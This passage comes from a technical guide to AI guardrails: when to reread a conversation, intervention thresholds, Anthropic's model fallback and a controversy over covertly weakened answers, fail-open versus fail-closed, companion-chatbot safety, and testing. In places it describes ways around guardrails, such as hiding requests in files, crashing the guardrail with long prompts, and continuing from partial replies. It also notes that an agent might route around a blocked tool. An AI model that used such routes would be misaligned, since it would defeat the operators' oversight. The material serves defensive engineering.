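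Using GPT-4o mini to reread a short conversation after every turn costs little. Mishra and colleagues estimate that reading an eight-turn conversation once costs about $0.0003. Rereading it after each of the eight turns would raise that to roughly $0.00135, or $1,350 for a million conversations. They consider the model too expensive for reading transcripts at even moderate scale, but the one to three seconds of delay and the need to send private conversations to another company are stronger objections.

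A running score isn't automatically fast either. Mishra and colleagues' signals took 73 milliseconds per turn to compute in an eight-turn conversation, only slightly less than the 84 milliseconds Llama Guard 3 1B needed to read the full transcript. At 128 turns, the signals took 1.7 seconds because the software recalculated them from the whole history each time. Updating the previous total instead would avoid this. THRD added a delay too long for ordinary chat, about 15 to 22 seconds per turn on one consumer graphics card, mostly spent analysing the history.

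Explanations based on a running score are easier to produce but often less useful. Mishra and colleagues propose a record that lists the signals behind each intervention. A reviewer can check that the drift score rose from 0.2 to 0.6, but that isn't a reason to think the user did anything wrong. A model that reads the transcript can generate an explanation of how the three prescription questions fit together, which a reviewer can assess and a customer can dispute.

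Rereading also works only if the guardrail can use the extra text. *TRACE* gives Llama Guard 3 the whole conversation and tells it that a harmless-looking message is unsafe if the conversation is steering towards harm. But when *Conf-Guard* compared versions of Llama Guard 3 1B, the one that saw the history did worse on artificial attacks. With both versions stopping 5% of harmless conversations, it missed 73.1% of one set of attacks, while the version that saw only the current turn missed 47.6%. The history made little difference on human-written attacks.

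Small models may struggle to connect distant facts. In Deng and colleagues' tests of assistants on everyday tasks like the one with the cutting board, Claude Opus 5.5 handled the risk safely in 92.7% of conversations and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did so in 2.9%. The Qwen model stayed below 10% even when written descriptions replaced the photographs. The tests covered assistants rather than guardrails that look specifically for danger, but most guardrail models are no larger than the Qwen model.

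For products with long conversations, the two methods work best as a cascade. When a running score exceeds a low limit, a stronger model reads the transcript, and only that model can flag the conversation. With a limit of 0.6 in the earlier example, turns at 0.3 would trigger a reading at turn 3, and the engineer's questions would trigger one at turn 4. The engineer would wait a moment instead of losing the conversation. Because the running score cannot detect harm spread across turns that each look harmless, the stronger model should also read the transcript at regular intervals, perhaps every ten turns, whatever the score.

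The pharmacy's conversations are probably short enough that it can skip the running score. Its guardrail can read the whole conversation at each turn, if the pharmacy first confirms on its own examples that the history helps. The current policy has the guardrail label only the customer's latest message. The pharmacy should change it so that the guardrail judges that message in light of the earlier ones, and should add the three prescription questions as an example.

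## Choosing what happens when the threshold is crossed

When the pharmacy's guardrail flags the third prescription question, the system can block it, ask what the customer needs, pass the conversation to a member of staff, or just keep a record. The choice affects where the threshold should be, because wrongly warning a harmless user does much less damage than wrongly ending their conversation.

### From logging to human review

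| Action | Effect on a harmless user | What a harmful user can still get |
|---|---|---|
| Log the exchange | Some lost privacy | The full answer |
| Ask for clarification | One extra message | The full answer, after a plausible lie |
| Warn | A notice to read | The full answer |
| Limit tools | Some tasks stay unfinished | Text, but fewer actions |
| Hand to another model | A weaker answer | Whatever the weaker model can provide |
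| Stop the reply | No answer, or part of one | Any text shown before the stop |
| End the session | Loss of the conversation | Another attempt in a new session |
| Send to human review | A delay, and a stranger reading the conversation | Little, if the reviewer decides before the reply goes out |

The order is approximate. Human review comes last because it can delay a reply or lead to a ban, but a reviewer can also read logged exchanges later without interrupting anyone.

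Logging is a good way to try out a threshold. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests between applications and AI models, has a logging-only mode, described in its *Guardrails*. In this mode, the guardrail scans each exchange after the reply has finished, so it adds no delay, and LiteLLM records which exchanges the guardrail would have blocked.

A clarifying question helps most when the system can act safely on any answer. If a customer asks what dose of a medicine is dangerous, the system can ask whether someone has already taken the tablets, then give emergency advice if the answer is yes or the normal maximum dose if it is no. This is better than asking why the customer wants to know, which mostly invites anyone with bad intentions to lie.

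Limiting tools suits agents, which can do more damage by acting than by writing. LiteLLM can send a guardrail the list of available tools and the user's identity, so the guardrail can block a particular tool for a particular user. According to its *Guardrail Behavior* documentation, the AISIX gateway reports a blocked tool call to the agent as an ordinary tool result marked as an error. The agent can then continue with the rest of the task, but it might also look for a way around the block.

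Stopping a reply doesn't help if the user has already read the harmful part. In NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source library, one setting controls whether the user receives each chunk of a reply before or after it is checked. NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ* recommends checking first when the policy requires it, although this adds some delay.

A system can also end a session by accident. Many chat applications resend the whole conversation with every request, and AISIX checks all of it by default. One flagged message can therefore block every later request, even a harmless one. An operator can limit the check to the latest turn, but then the guardrail can't detect harm that builds up over several turns.

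### Why a milder action needs less evidence

The cost rule for blocking extends to any pair of actions. Let *h* be the cost of an action when the exchange is harmless and *m* its cost when the exchange is harmful. Moving from a milder action *a* to a stronger action *b* is worthwhile when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > (*h*<sub>*b*</sub> − *h*<sub>*a*</sub>) / (*m*<sub>*a*</sub> − *m*<sub>*b*</sub>),

where *p* is the calibrated probability of harm. The top of the fraction is the extra burden on harmless users, and the bottom is the extra harm prevented.

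Suppose, as before, that a wrongful block counts as a loss of 1 and a harmful answer as a loss of 99. The operator adds a fallback to a weaker model, which counts as a loss of 0.1 when the request is harmless and 9.9, a tenth of the full loss, when it is harmful. The table gives the average loss from each action for three requests.

| Probability of harm | Allow | Fall back | Block | Cheapest action |
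|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.00 | Allow |
| 2% | 1.98 | 0.30 | 0.98 | Fall back |
| 30% | 29.70 | 3.04 | 0.70 | Block |

The formula gives two thresholds. The system should fall back when the probability of harm is above about 0.11% and block when it is above about 8.3%. When blocking was the only option, the threshold was 1%. With the fallback added, the system intervenes at a much lower probability of harm but blocks far less often.

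The case for falling back to a weaker model depends on that model being much less dangerous. If its answers did half as much damage as the stronger model's, instead of a tenth, the fallback would be the best choice only between 0.2% and 1.8%. If they did just as much damage, it would never be the best choice. An operator should therefore test what the weaker model does with flagged requests before relying on it.

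Low thresholds also produce many more flags. People stop reading warnings that appear too often, and reviewers have limited time, so mild actions like these become less effective if the system uses them constantly.

### How Anthropic's fallback works

Anthropic's recent models fall back to another model for some kinds of request and block others. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

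| Classifier | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology and chemistry | Falls back to Opus 5 | Falls back to Opus 5 | No fallback; safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's |
| Frontier AI development | Falls back to Opus 5 | Falls back to Opus 5 | No such classifier |
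| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

Cybersecurity requests probably skip Opus 5 because its classifiers would flag many of them again. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract reasoning to prevent distillation, which here means training a rival model on Claude's output. Falling back to a weaker model would make little sense in this case, since Anthropic protects the weaker models' reasoning too. Honest developers can trigger the block by asking for a "reasoning" field in structured output. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* suggests asking for a short explanation instead.

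Anthropic's apps fall back to the weaker model automatically. It answers in the same conversation, with a notice explaining the switch and a label showing which model answered. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Anthropic suggests editing the flagged request before switching back, because it is still in the conversation and may trigger another fallback. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flag pauses the conversation and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

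The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results, saved memories and data from connected services. Exploit code in a security report can therefore trigger a fallback when a user asks for a summary of the report. If the classifiers checked only typed messages, an attacker could get around them by putting the request in a file. But the wider check makes a false positive harder to understand, because the user may never have seen the text that caused it.

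If a classifier flags a reply partway through, what happens next depends on whether the developer uses streaming and fallback to a weaker model. With both on, the user keeps the text already shown, and the weaker model continues from it. With fallback but no streaming, the weaker model starts again without seeing the partial reply. Without fallback, Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial reply. Continuing from the partial reply is smoother, but the stronger model's text may help the weaker model complete a harmful answer. An operator who copies this design should check whether it does.

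Developers who use Anthropic's API must turn on fallback themselves. Otherwise, a flagged request returns a refusal with a category, such as "cyber", under the same HTTP status code as a normal answer. Monitoring that counts only errors will miss these refusals. Developers can let Anthropic choose the fallback model or list up to three models themselves. After a fallback, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour, which avoids repeated refusals.

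The fallback model also needs enough capacity, because the API returns the original refusal if that model is overloaded or over its rate limit. Agents that start other agents need care, because calls made from inside a tool don't inherit the fallback setting.

### Who pays for a flagged request

If a classifier stops a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges for it only when the reason is biology, frontier AI development or extracting reasoning, so early refusals over cybersecurity or general harms are free. If the classifier stops a reply partway through, Anthropic charges for the input and the text already written, whatever the category. The fallback model's answer costs extra, at that model's rates.

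The charges are meant to make it expensive to test the classifiers with huge numbers of requests. Anthropic applies them to early refusals only in the categories where it measures the fewest false positives, which follows the same logic as the two thresholds. Some harmless users still pay for a refusal.

Switching models could also be expensive because each model keeps its own cache of the conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) estimates costs on a coding benchmark using a rate of 0.1 times the normal input price to read a token from the cache and 1.25 times to write one. At those rates, moving a cached conversation of 100,000 tokens to another model would cost as much as 125,000 ordinary input tokens, compared with 10,000 for rereading it with the same model. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund that removes the difference. Anthropic's fallback tools apply the refund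 automatically, but developers who write their own retry have to claim it within five minutes.

### The dispute over invisible safeguards

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, one of the model's safeguards made its answers worse without notifying the user, instead of refusing the request or switching models. The safeguard applied to requests about developing frontier AI models, such as designing chips or building systems to train large models.

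*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card's original description of the methods, which included changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations and adding a small set of fine-tuned weights. Anthropic expected these methods to affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, and the company said it was also worried about speeding up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said it hid the intervention because people can probe a visible safeguard, and making one robust takes time. An invisible safeguard could be narrower, which would allow the company to release the model quickly with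 very few false positives.

This argument has some merit, because an attacker who sees a refusal knows at once that a wording has failed. If the system only weakens the answer, the attacker has to work out whether it is worse than it should be. But this advantage may not last, particularly in AI development, where an engineer can often run the suggested code and measure how well it works.

Users objected that they could receive a deliberately weakened answer and mistake it for the best the model could produce. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that open-model researchers and people who usually support AI safety measures had criticised the policy. The researcher Nathan Lambert called it "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic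 behaviour.

The objection is stronger than the 0.03% figure suggests. Once users know that a system may secretly weaken its answers, they have reason to doubt any poor answer about AI development. If the classifier wrongly flagged a researcher's work, the researcher could waste days on bad advice and wouldn't know to report the mistake. Anthropic relies partly on such reports to make its classifiers more precise.

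Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. This fits its earlier claim that a visible safeguard has to be broader.

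Anthropic kept the restriction itself in place. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that the company also defended it on national security grounds, as a way to protect the lead of the US and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs them. This defense didn't address the objection from critics such as Jeremy Howard of Fast.ai that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while restricting everyone else.

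An operator can reasonably keep the exact threshold and the triggering phrase secret, since both would help attackers. It should still tell users when a safeguard has changed their answer and give the general category of risk. That is enough for a harmless user to rephrase the request, complain or go elsewhere.

### What fallback does to benchmarks

Even a visible fallback makes a model harder to evaluate, because a test of Fable 5 may partly measure Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials and scored 84.3%. Mythos 5, which is the same model without those safeguards, scored 88.0%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%.

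If the safeguards made no difference to the other trials, the ones that fell back scored about 18 points lower on average than they would have with Mythos 5. Across the whole test, Opus 4.8 was only 5.3 points behind Mythos 5. The classifiers may have flagged the tasks where Mythos 5 had the biggest advantage, or switching models partway through may have lowered scores. With only 89 tasks, chance could also explain part of the gap.

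Outside evaluators had to decide how to score such answers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus on about 8% of the tasks in the company's main index, and included the Opus answers in the score. An overall average can hide a severe loss in one field. In Vals AI's tests, counting refusals as failures sharply cut Fable 5's graduate-level science score but lowered its overall index score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

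On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% when Fable 5 completed the task itself and 17.6% when Opus 4.8 took over. That difference doesn't measure how much the fallback lowers the pass rate, because the classifiers' flags determined which tasks went into each group. Scoring only the unflagged tasks has the same problem, since they may be easier or harder than average.

An evaluator who doesn't check for refusals may overlook them. *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, Inspect, warns that a refusal usually scores zero and then looks like a real failure. Inspect can stop with an error when the model refuses, or switch to a fallback model and record which model answered. Evaluators should publish the score with fallbacks, the score with refusals counted as failures, and the share of tasks affected. They should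 also give the test date, because a developer can change its classifiers at any time.

### When the guardrail itself fails

A guardrail can also time out, crash or return an answer the system can't read. A system that "fails open" lets the exchange continue unchecked, and one that "fails closed" stops it.

The case for failing open is that most unchecked exchanges are harmless. If a guardrail fails at random on 0.1% of ten million exchanges, 10,000 go unchecked. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, on average only one of those unchecked exchanges is harmful. Failing closed would block the other 9,999 to stop that one, which makes sense only if a miss is at least about 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block.

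The case for failing closed is that guardrail failures may not be random. An attacker might discover that very long prompts make the guardrail time out, and then use them to send harmful requests. If one in 100 unchecked exchanges were harmful, failing closed would be worthwhile when a miss was only 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless exchange. But failing closed also lets anyone who can crash the guardrail shut down the whole product.

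By default, LiteLLM blocks a request if the guardrail fails to check it. LiteLLM's *Generic Guardrail API* describes two settings for changing this, one for an unreachable guardrail and a broader one for any error, including a garbled response. It advises operators to let traffic through on every error only if availability matters more to them than security. LiteLLM logs each unchecked request at its "critical" level, so operators can count these requests and set an alert for them.

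LiteLLM can also retry a check that times out or loses its connection. This may avoid the choice, but each retry gets the full time limit again. With a five-second limit and one retry, a user could wait ten seconds before the system decides what to do.

Other products have different defaults for when a guardrail fails to run. Mend's software lets the request continue unless the developer chooses the strict setting. AISIX used to fail open for guardrails whose configuration file didn't specify a choice, but version 0.11.0 changed the default to failing closed. NeMo Guardrails has no single policy, so NVIDIA recommends testing each required check with timeouts, errors and malformed results.

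The same system can fail closed in one situation and open in another. The default settings in Fiddler's instructions for connecting its guardrail to LiteLLM block a request if the system can't reach Fiddler, but let it through if a check inside Fiddler times out. An operator who tested only by disconnecting the guardrail would wrongly conclude that the system always fails closed.

A system that fails closed can still do more than show an error message. It could use a simpler backup guardrail, turn off risky tools or send requests to a weaker model until the main guardrail recovers. The pharmacy could fail closed with a fixed message that gives its phone number and tells customers to call emergency services about a suspected poisoning. A parent whose toddler has swallowed iron tablets would then get useful advice during an outage.

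These settings apply only where the gateway tries to run a check. AISIX doesn't screen files uploaded or downloaded through its Files API, even if every guardrail is set to fail closed, and its usage records don't show that the check was skipped. An operator should send known harmful examples through every route into the product, including file uploads, while the guardrail is working normally.

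## Guarding role-play and companion chatbots

A companion chatbot plays a lasting character, such as a friend, a partner or a figure from a television series, and talks to the same user over weeks or months. Character.AI and Replika are the best-known examples. The developer instructs the base model to stay in character, which users want, but this can lead the model to treat a real request or real distress as part of the story. In *Beyond Her*, a study of role-play companions by Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), a participant asked a chatbot playing Walter White, the drug maker from *Breaking Bad*, whether he would rather die or go to prison. The model answered in character that he would choose death. But the participant belonged to the study's most distressed group, and the model could not reliably tell whether such a question was about the plot or the participant's own life.

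A guardrail model doesn't take part in the role-play, so it can classify text by the effect it would have outside the fiction. For example, it can flag working instructions for something dangerous even if a wizard recites them, and allow a threat to a dragon because it endangers nobody.

A guardrail that lacks the story's context can also make the opposite mistake and flag harmless fiction. Villains threaten people, crime novels contain murders, and adults write dark scenes together by choice. *Clio* (2024), a study of how people use Anthropic's Claude, found that the company's classifiers had wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. Fiction is too common to treat as an edge case. In *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), 34% of the conversations studied included requests for fiction, defined broadly enough to include speculative scenarios.

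Strict safety training in the base model has a similar drawback. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) ranked models on playing villains. Performance fell the most in villainous roles for models known for strong safety training, such as Claude, and models often replaced scheming with shallow aggression. This is an argument for letting the base model play the villain and leaving more of the checking to a guardrail, if the guardrail handles fiction well.

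### Three scenes from a storytelling app

| | User's message | What the guardrail needs to see | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional threat | "I draw my sword. 'Captain, your ship burns at dawn!'" | The earlier turns, which introduce the captain as a character | Continue the story |
| Usable instructions | "The forger teaches her apprentice to alter a prescription. Make every step accurate." | The reply, and whether its steps would work | Write the scene without working steps |
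| The user's own distress | "My knight is tired of pretending. Nobody at the castle would miss him. He has a maths exam on Monday." | The earlier turns, and anything the user has said about their own life | Pause the story and ask how the user is |

The first message looks worse alone than in context. That judgement would change if the captain had the same name as a classmate the user had complained about earlier.

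In reply to the second message, a good scene can show that the forger is skilled without teaching the reader to forge. A guardrail that reads the reply can ignore the names, dialogue and scenery and check whether the rest is a procedure someone could follow.

The third message contains nothing that most policies forbid, but it mentions an exam, which doesn't belong in a castle and suggests the user may be talking about their own life. Without the exam, the message could be an ordinary line for a sad knight, and no guardrail could be confident whether the user was speaking personally or in character.

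*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of AI companions, used a language model to label users' messages. The model was instructed to judge each message in context, because the context shows whether the user is role-playing, and to put collaborative role-play without real distress in the same class as casual chat. An operator could copy both rules into a run-time policy.

### How guardrail models do on fiction

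*Reflect-Guard* (Lin, You and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on 1,699 prompts. Of these, 796 used role-play, fiction or a similar framing, including both harmful and harmless prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples to write a short analysis of the framing before its verdict. The false-positive rates in the table are calculated from the precision and catch rates they published.

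| | Llama Guard 3 | Reflect-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught, with framing | 51.3% | 92.1% |
| Harmless prompts flagged, with framing | About 7% | About 28% |
| Harmful prompts caught, without framing | 78.7% | 81.6% |
| Harmless prompts flagged, without framing | About 2.5% | About 3% |

(The paper's own count of wrongful flags rises from 34 to 142, but its percentages imply about 44 before the fine-tuning.)

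Reflect-Guard mostly became more likely to flag framed prompts, whether or not they were harmful. Llama Guard 3 flagged harmful framed prompts about seven times as often as harmless ones, while Reflect-Guard flagged them only about three times as often. In a storytelling app where one request in 100 is harmful, Reflect-Guard would wrongly flag about 51 more requests for each additional harmful one it caught. That number would probably be lower for ordinary stories, because the harmless prompts in the test resemble attacks in structure. Before adopting such a model, an operator should check whether lowering the threshold on Llama Guard 3 would catch as many harmful requests with fewer false flags.

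The training data may explain some of the false positives. Of the 1,000 examples, 773 were harmful, and the model that wrote the analyses had instructions to look for role-play and fictional scenarios as attack techniques. Reflect-Guard therefore had few chances to learn what harmless role-play looks like. It flagged a story set at a hacking competition but let through a request from a supposed novelist writing a thriller about money laundering. The obvious next step is to try adding more harmless fiction to the training data.

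*GLiGuard* (2026) describes the same two errors in another guardrail, which missed harmful requests inside elaborate stories and wrongly flagged harmless uses of trigger words. Some apparent misses were faults in the test. For example, one benchmark labelled a request for the driving licence number of Frodo Baggins, a fictional character, as harmful.

Flag rates on real role-play are hard to interpret for a similar reason. *Clio* lists a group of conversations with "unconstrained fictional roleplay" on sensitive themes as a possible source of missed violations, because Anthropic's classifiers flagged only 31% of those conversations. But some of the other 69% may not have broken any rules.

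*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) tested a guardrail built for companion chatbots by adding it to five base models as a supervisory layer. Across 498 conversations, the number with concerning content fell from 64 to 26, and the layer wrongly flagged 22 of 433 appropriate ones. The rate of wrongful flags ranged from zero with Claude Sonnet 4 to about 16% with the small Gemma 3 1B, so an operator can't assume a published rate will hold for a different base model.

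### What *Beyond Her* found over a week of role-play

Deng and colleagues interviewed 16 users of role-play companions and then followed 102 adults in Australia who had used such apps before. They built a platform on which GPT-4.1 played 500 characters popular on Character.AI. Participants chatted on the platform for seven days and did not use it for the next seven. The researchers sorted them into four groups based on questionnaires about depression, loneliness and social anxiety. OpenAI's moderation tool screened all 17,305 exchanges, and two of the researchers checked the flagged ones.

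| Group | Participants | Exchanges flagged | Flagged for self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 57 | 24.2% | 0.39% |
| Mainly anxious | 12 | 6.0% | 0.08% |
| Mildly distressed | 10 | 11.2% | 0.36% |
| High on all three scales | 23 | 8.8% | 0.65% |

The healthy group had by far the highest flag rate. About 97% of all flags were for violence or harassment, and many of these exchanges were probably fight scenes. One of the paper's examples of harassment is a chat with a Spider-Man character about "fat cats", meaning the rich. The total number of flags is therefore a poor guide to who needs help. Self-harm was the only category in which the most distressed group had the highest rate. That group had only 26 such exchanges, so one or two people could account for the difference.

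Deng and colleagues argue that the timing of flags matters more than their number. On average, the first flag came 13% to 46% of the way through a day's conversation and the last came 51% to 93% through. They take this as a sign that risk emerges after some rapport has built up. But flags scattered at random would show much the same pattern, since three random flags fall, on average, a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the way through.

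They also found that flags were less regular in the three vulnerable groups. In the anxious group, the stretch between the first and last flag covered 5% of the conversation on one day and over 60% on another. In the healthy group, it usually stayed between 40% and 50%. This is weak evidence too, because an average over 12 people varies about twice as much by chance as an average over 57.

Deng and colleagues propose feeding the guardrail's verdicts into statistics that cover days as well as single conversations. A platform would track how long flagged stretches last, whether their timing has become erratic, and how often a serious category such as self-harm recurs. If it found a worrying pattern, it would reassess the user's situation and offer support at the end of a session or soon afterwards. The proposal extends the idea of a running session score, but they did not build or test it.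 Repeated self-harm flags look like the most useful of these signals, and erratic timing looks like the least useful because much of it can arise by chance.

The case for support after a session rests partly on a reported rebound in depression scores, which fell in the mildly distressed group during the week of chatting and rose again the week after. The paper reports the rise as significant, with *p* = 0.040, but its test statistic of 1.05 corresponds to a *p* of about 0.29, so at least one of the two numbers is wrong. Over the full two weeks, scores fell in both this group and the most distressed group. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chats affected the scores.

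### Crisis banners, routing and age signals

The mildest measure in use is a message beside the conversation. Anthropic runs a small classifier on Claude.ai that flags possible suicidal thoughts and fiction centred on suicide or self-harm, and Claude.ai then shows a banner with helplines. Because the classifier deliberately includes fiction, Anthropic doesn't have to work out whether a character's despair is the user's own. This is sensible, since a banner hardly inconveniences a novelist.

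Stronger measures need better evidence. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users express suicidal intent in a given week. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among a million users, it would flag 1,350 correctly and almost 10,000 wrongly. That many false alarms is acceptable if the guardrail only shows a banner, but not if it triggers a call to someone's parents or the police.

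OpenAI has said that it sends conversations to human reviewers when it detects a plan to harm others, and that it may refer an imminent threat to the police. At the time of the statement, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Reviewers need to see the whole role-play, or they may mistake a fictional character, such as a pirate captain, for a real person.

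OpenAI also routes sensitive messages to a different model, a practice it began testing in September 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch is temporary, that the system decides whether to switch for each message, and that ChatGPT tells users which model is active when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). This routing is meant to give the user a more careful model, unlike fallback for misuse, which gives them a less capable one. In a companion app, the second model could also answer without the persona.

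There is little public evidence on how well the router itself works. OpenAI published scores for an October 2025 update to GPT-5's default chat model. On a new set of mental-health tests, the share of replies without disallowed content rose from 27.3% to 92.6%, and on emotional reliance it rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. These scores compare two versions of the chat model, and another language model graded the replies. They don't measure how often the router misses a user in distress or interrupts a story unnecessarily.

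Distress can also emerge over several conversations. OpenAI now writes "safety summaries" that carry warning signs from earlier conversations into later ones, and mental health experts advised it on when to create them and how long to use them. The summaries might connect the knight's remark with something the user said last week, but they also keep a sensitive record of the user's distress.

Tests by outsiders suggest that general assistants handle crises better than companion apps. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) put several products through the same stages of a crisis. Companion apps and Grok 4.3 did the most harm, Gemini 3.1 Pro came in the middle, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did much less. The products differ in base model, persona and safeguards, so the ranking doesn't show how much any guardrail contributed. Common Sense Media (2026) found that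 Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back, but still advised teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support because it could not reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer.

Companion chatbots can also do harm by being agreeable. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) collected 1,674 test dialogues with Replika and found that supportive or mirroring replies could reinforce harmful behaviour. For example, "I'm proud of you for sticking to your plan" could encourage self-harm if the user's plan is to stop eating. A companion guardrail therefore has to assess each reply together with what it endorses.

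Age is the main extra signal for protecting minors. For younger users, Character.AI limits the choice of characters, makes the model more conservative and restricts open-ended chat, according to Deng and colleagues. An age signal lets an operator set a low threshold for romantic scenes with teenagers without imposing it on adults. It does not help protect distressed adults, and inferring distress from chats would mean building psychological profiles. Deng and colleagues suggest asking users at sign-up why they want a companion, which is less intrusive but depends on honest answers.

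### When breaking the role-play does harm

*Beyond Simulations* (2026) studied 20,000 real conversations with an AI therapist called Ash. The study's prompt for the model that reviewed transcripts includes warnings that a suicide flag is "jarring and distressing" for someone who isn't suicidal, and that people at risk often speak indirectly and missing them can have terrible consequences. These warnings are judgements, and the prompt includes no measurement of either harm.

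Deng and colleagues cite Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, who argue that reminding users that the chatbot is not human can also be risky. In *Beyond Her*, participants' mood sometimes dropped after a character refused a sexual request, even though the character stayed in role and joked about it. The mood ratings are too few to show whether reminders are risky, but a lonely person would plausibly feel rejected when a trusted character suddenly recites a disclaimer.

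The system should still respond to distress in a story, but it should treat offering help and interrupting the story as separate actions, and require more evidence before interrupting. For the knight, a low score could bring up a banner while the story continues. A higher score could replace the character's next line with a short question to the user and a button to resume the story. If the user plainly states an intention to hurt themselves, the system should stop the role-play, switch to the more careful model and offer a direct link to a crisis line. Ending the session would be the worst choice because it would leave the person alone.

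A chatbot playing a forger can refuse to give forgery instructions without breaking character, and the user loses very little. But when a user expresses distress in a story about a knight, an in-character reply leaves it unclear whether the chatbot is talking about the user or the knight.

### What companion-chatbot laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars operators from offering companion chatbots without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Under the protocol, operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and they must publish the protocol's details. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is an AI. At least every three hours, the operator must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. From July 2027,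 operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

The law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it probably covers some general assistants. It exempts bots used only for customer service, so the online pharmacy's assistant is probably exempt. A video-game character is exempt only if it talks only about the game and cannot discuss topics such as mental health.

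A second California law, SB 1119 (Adam's Law), replaces the rules for known minors. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators will have to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. For apps, the phone's operating system or app store will supply an age bracket. On the web, draft rules would allow facial age estimation or an ID check, but not self-reported age. If a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the operator must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Most duties start in July 2027.

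The law also requires persistent conversational memory to be off by default for children. Operators will need legal advice on whether this rule covers a guardrail's record of earlier warning signs.

The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, written just before the governor signed the law, says operators will be liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against romantic role-play with children, excessive flattery, and manipulation that isolates a child from friends and family. Standard guardrail categories such as violence and self-harm don't cover flattery or isolation, so operators will need new policies and training examples.

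Twelve states now have companion-chatbot laws, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer the user to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a procedure for escalating repeated or severe signs, which is hard to follow with a guardrail that scores each message without keeping a record of earlier ones.

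Neither SB 243 nor any of the requirements that Tobey and colleagues describe mentions a separate guardrail model. An operator could try to comply by training the companion itself to detect distress and give out a helpline number. But the companion is also instructed to stay in character, so a separate classifier is a safer way to comply, and it makes referrals easier to count. However, the referral count that California requires is a poor measure of detection, because an operator that sent a helpline number to every user playing a sad character would report more referrals than one that sent it only to users who needed help.

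## Testing the guardrail and the limits of testing

To find out how much harm a guardrail misses, an operator needs to test it first on examples whose correct labels are already known, then on real traffic for a period, and finally against people who try to break the system. An operator can't measure missed harm by counting referrals or flags.

### A test plan in six steps

| Step | What to run | Numbers to record |
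|---|---|---|
| 1. Harmful examples | Harmful exchanges that nobody used for training or for setting the threshold | Miss rate for each category of harm |
| 2. Harmless lookalikes | Harmless exchanges that share words or topics with harmful ones | False-positive rate on difficult cases |
| 3. Languages | The same examples in other languages | Both error rates for each language |
| 4. Long conversations | Whole conversations, harmful and harmless | Share of harmful ones stopped before the first unsafe reply; share of harmless ones flagged at any turn |
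| 5. Shadow mode | Ordinary traffic, while the system records scores and blocks nothing | Flag rate; share of flags that are correct |
| 6. Red-teaming | Attacks on the complete system by people and automated tools | Effort needed for the first bypass, and what it unlocks |

The harmful test examples have to differ from the training data in more than wording. Developers often multiply their examples by translating and paraphrasing them, so a random split can put one version of an attack in the training set and another in the test set. It is safer to hold out whole types of attack, or everything from one source.

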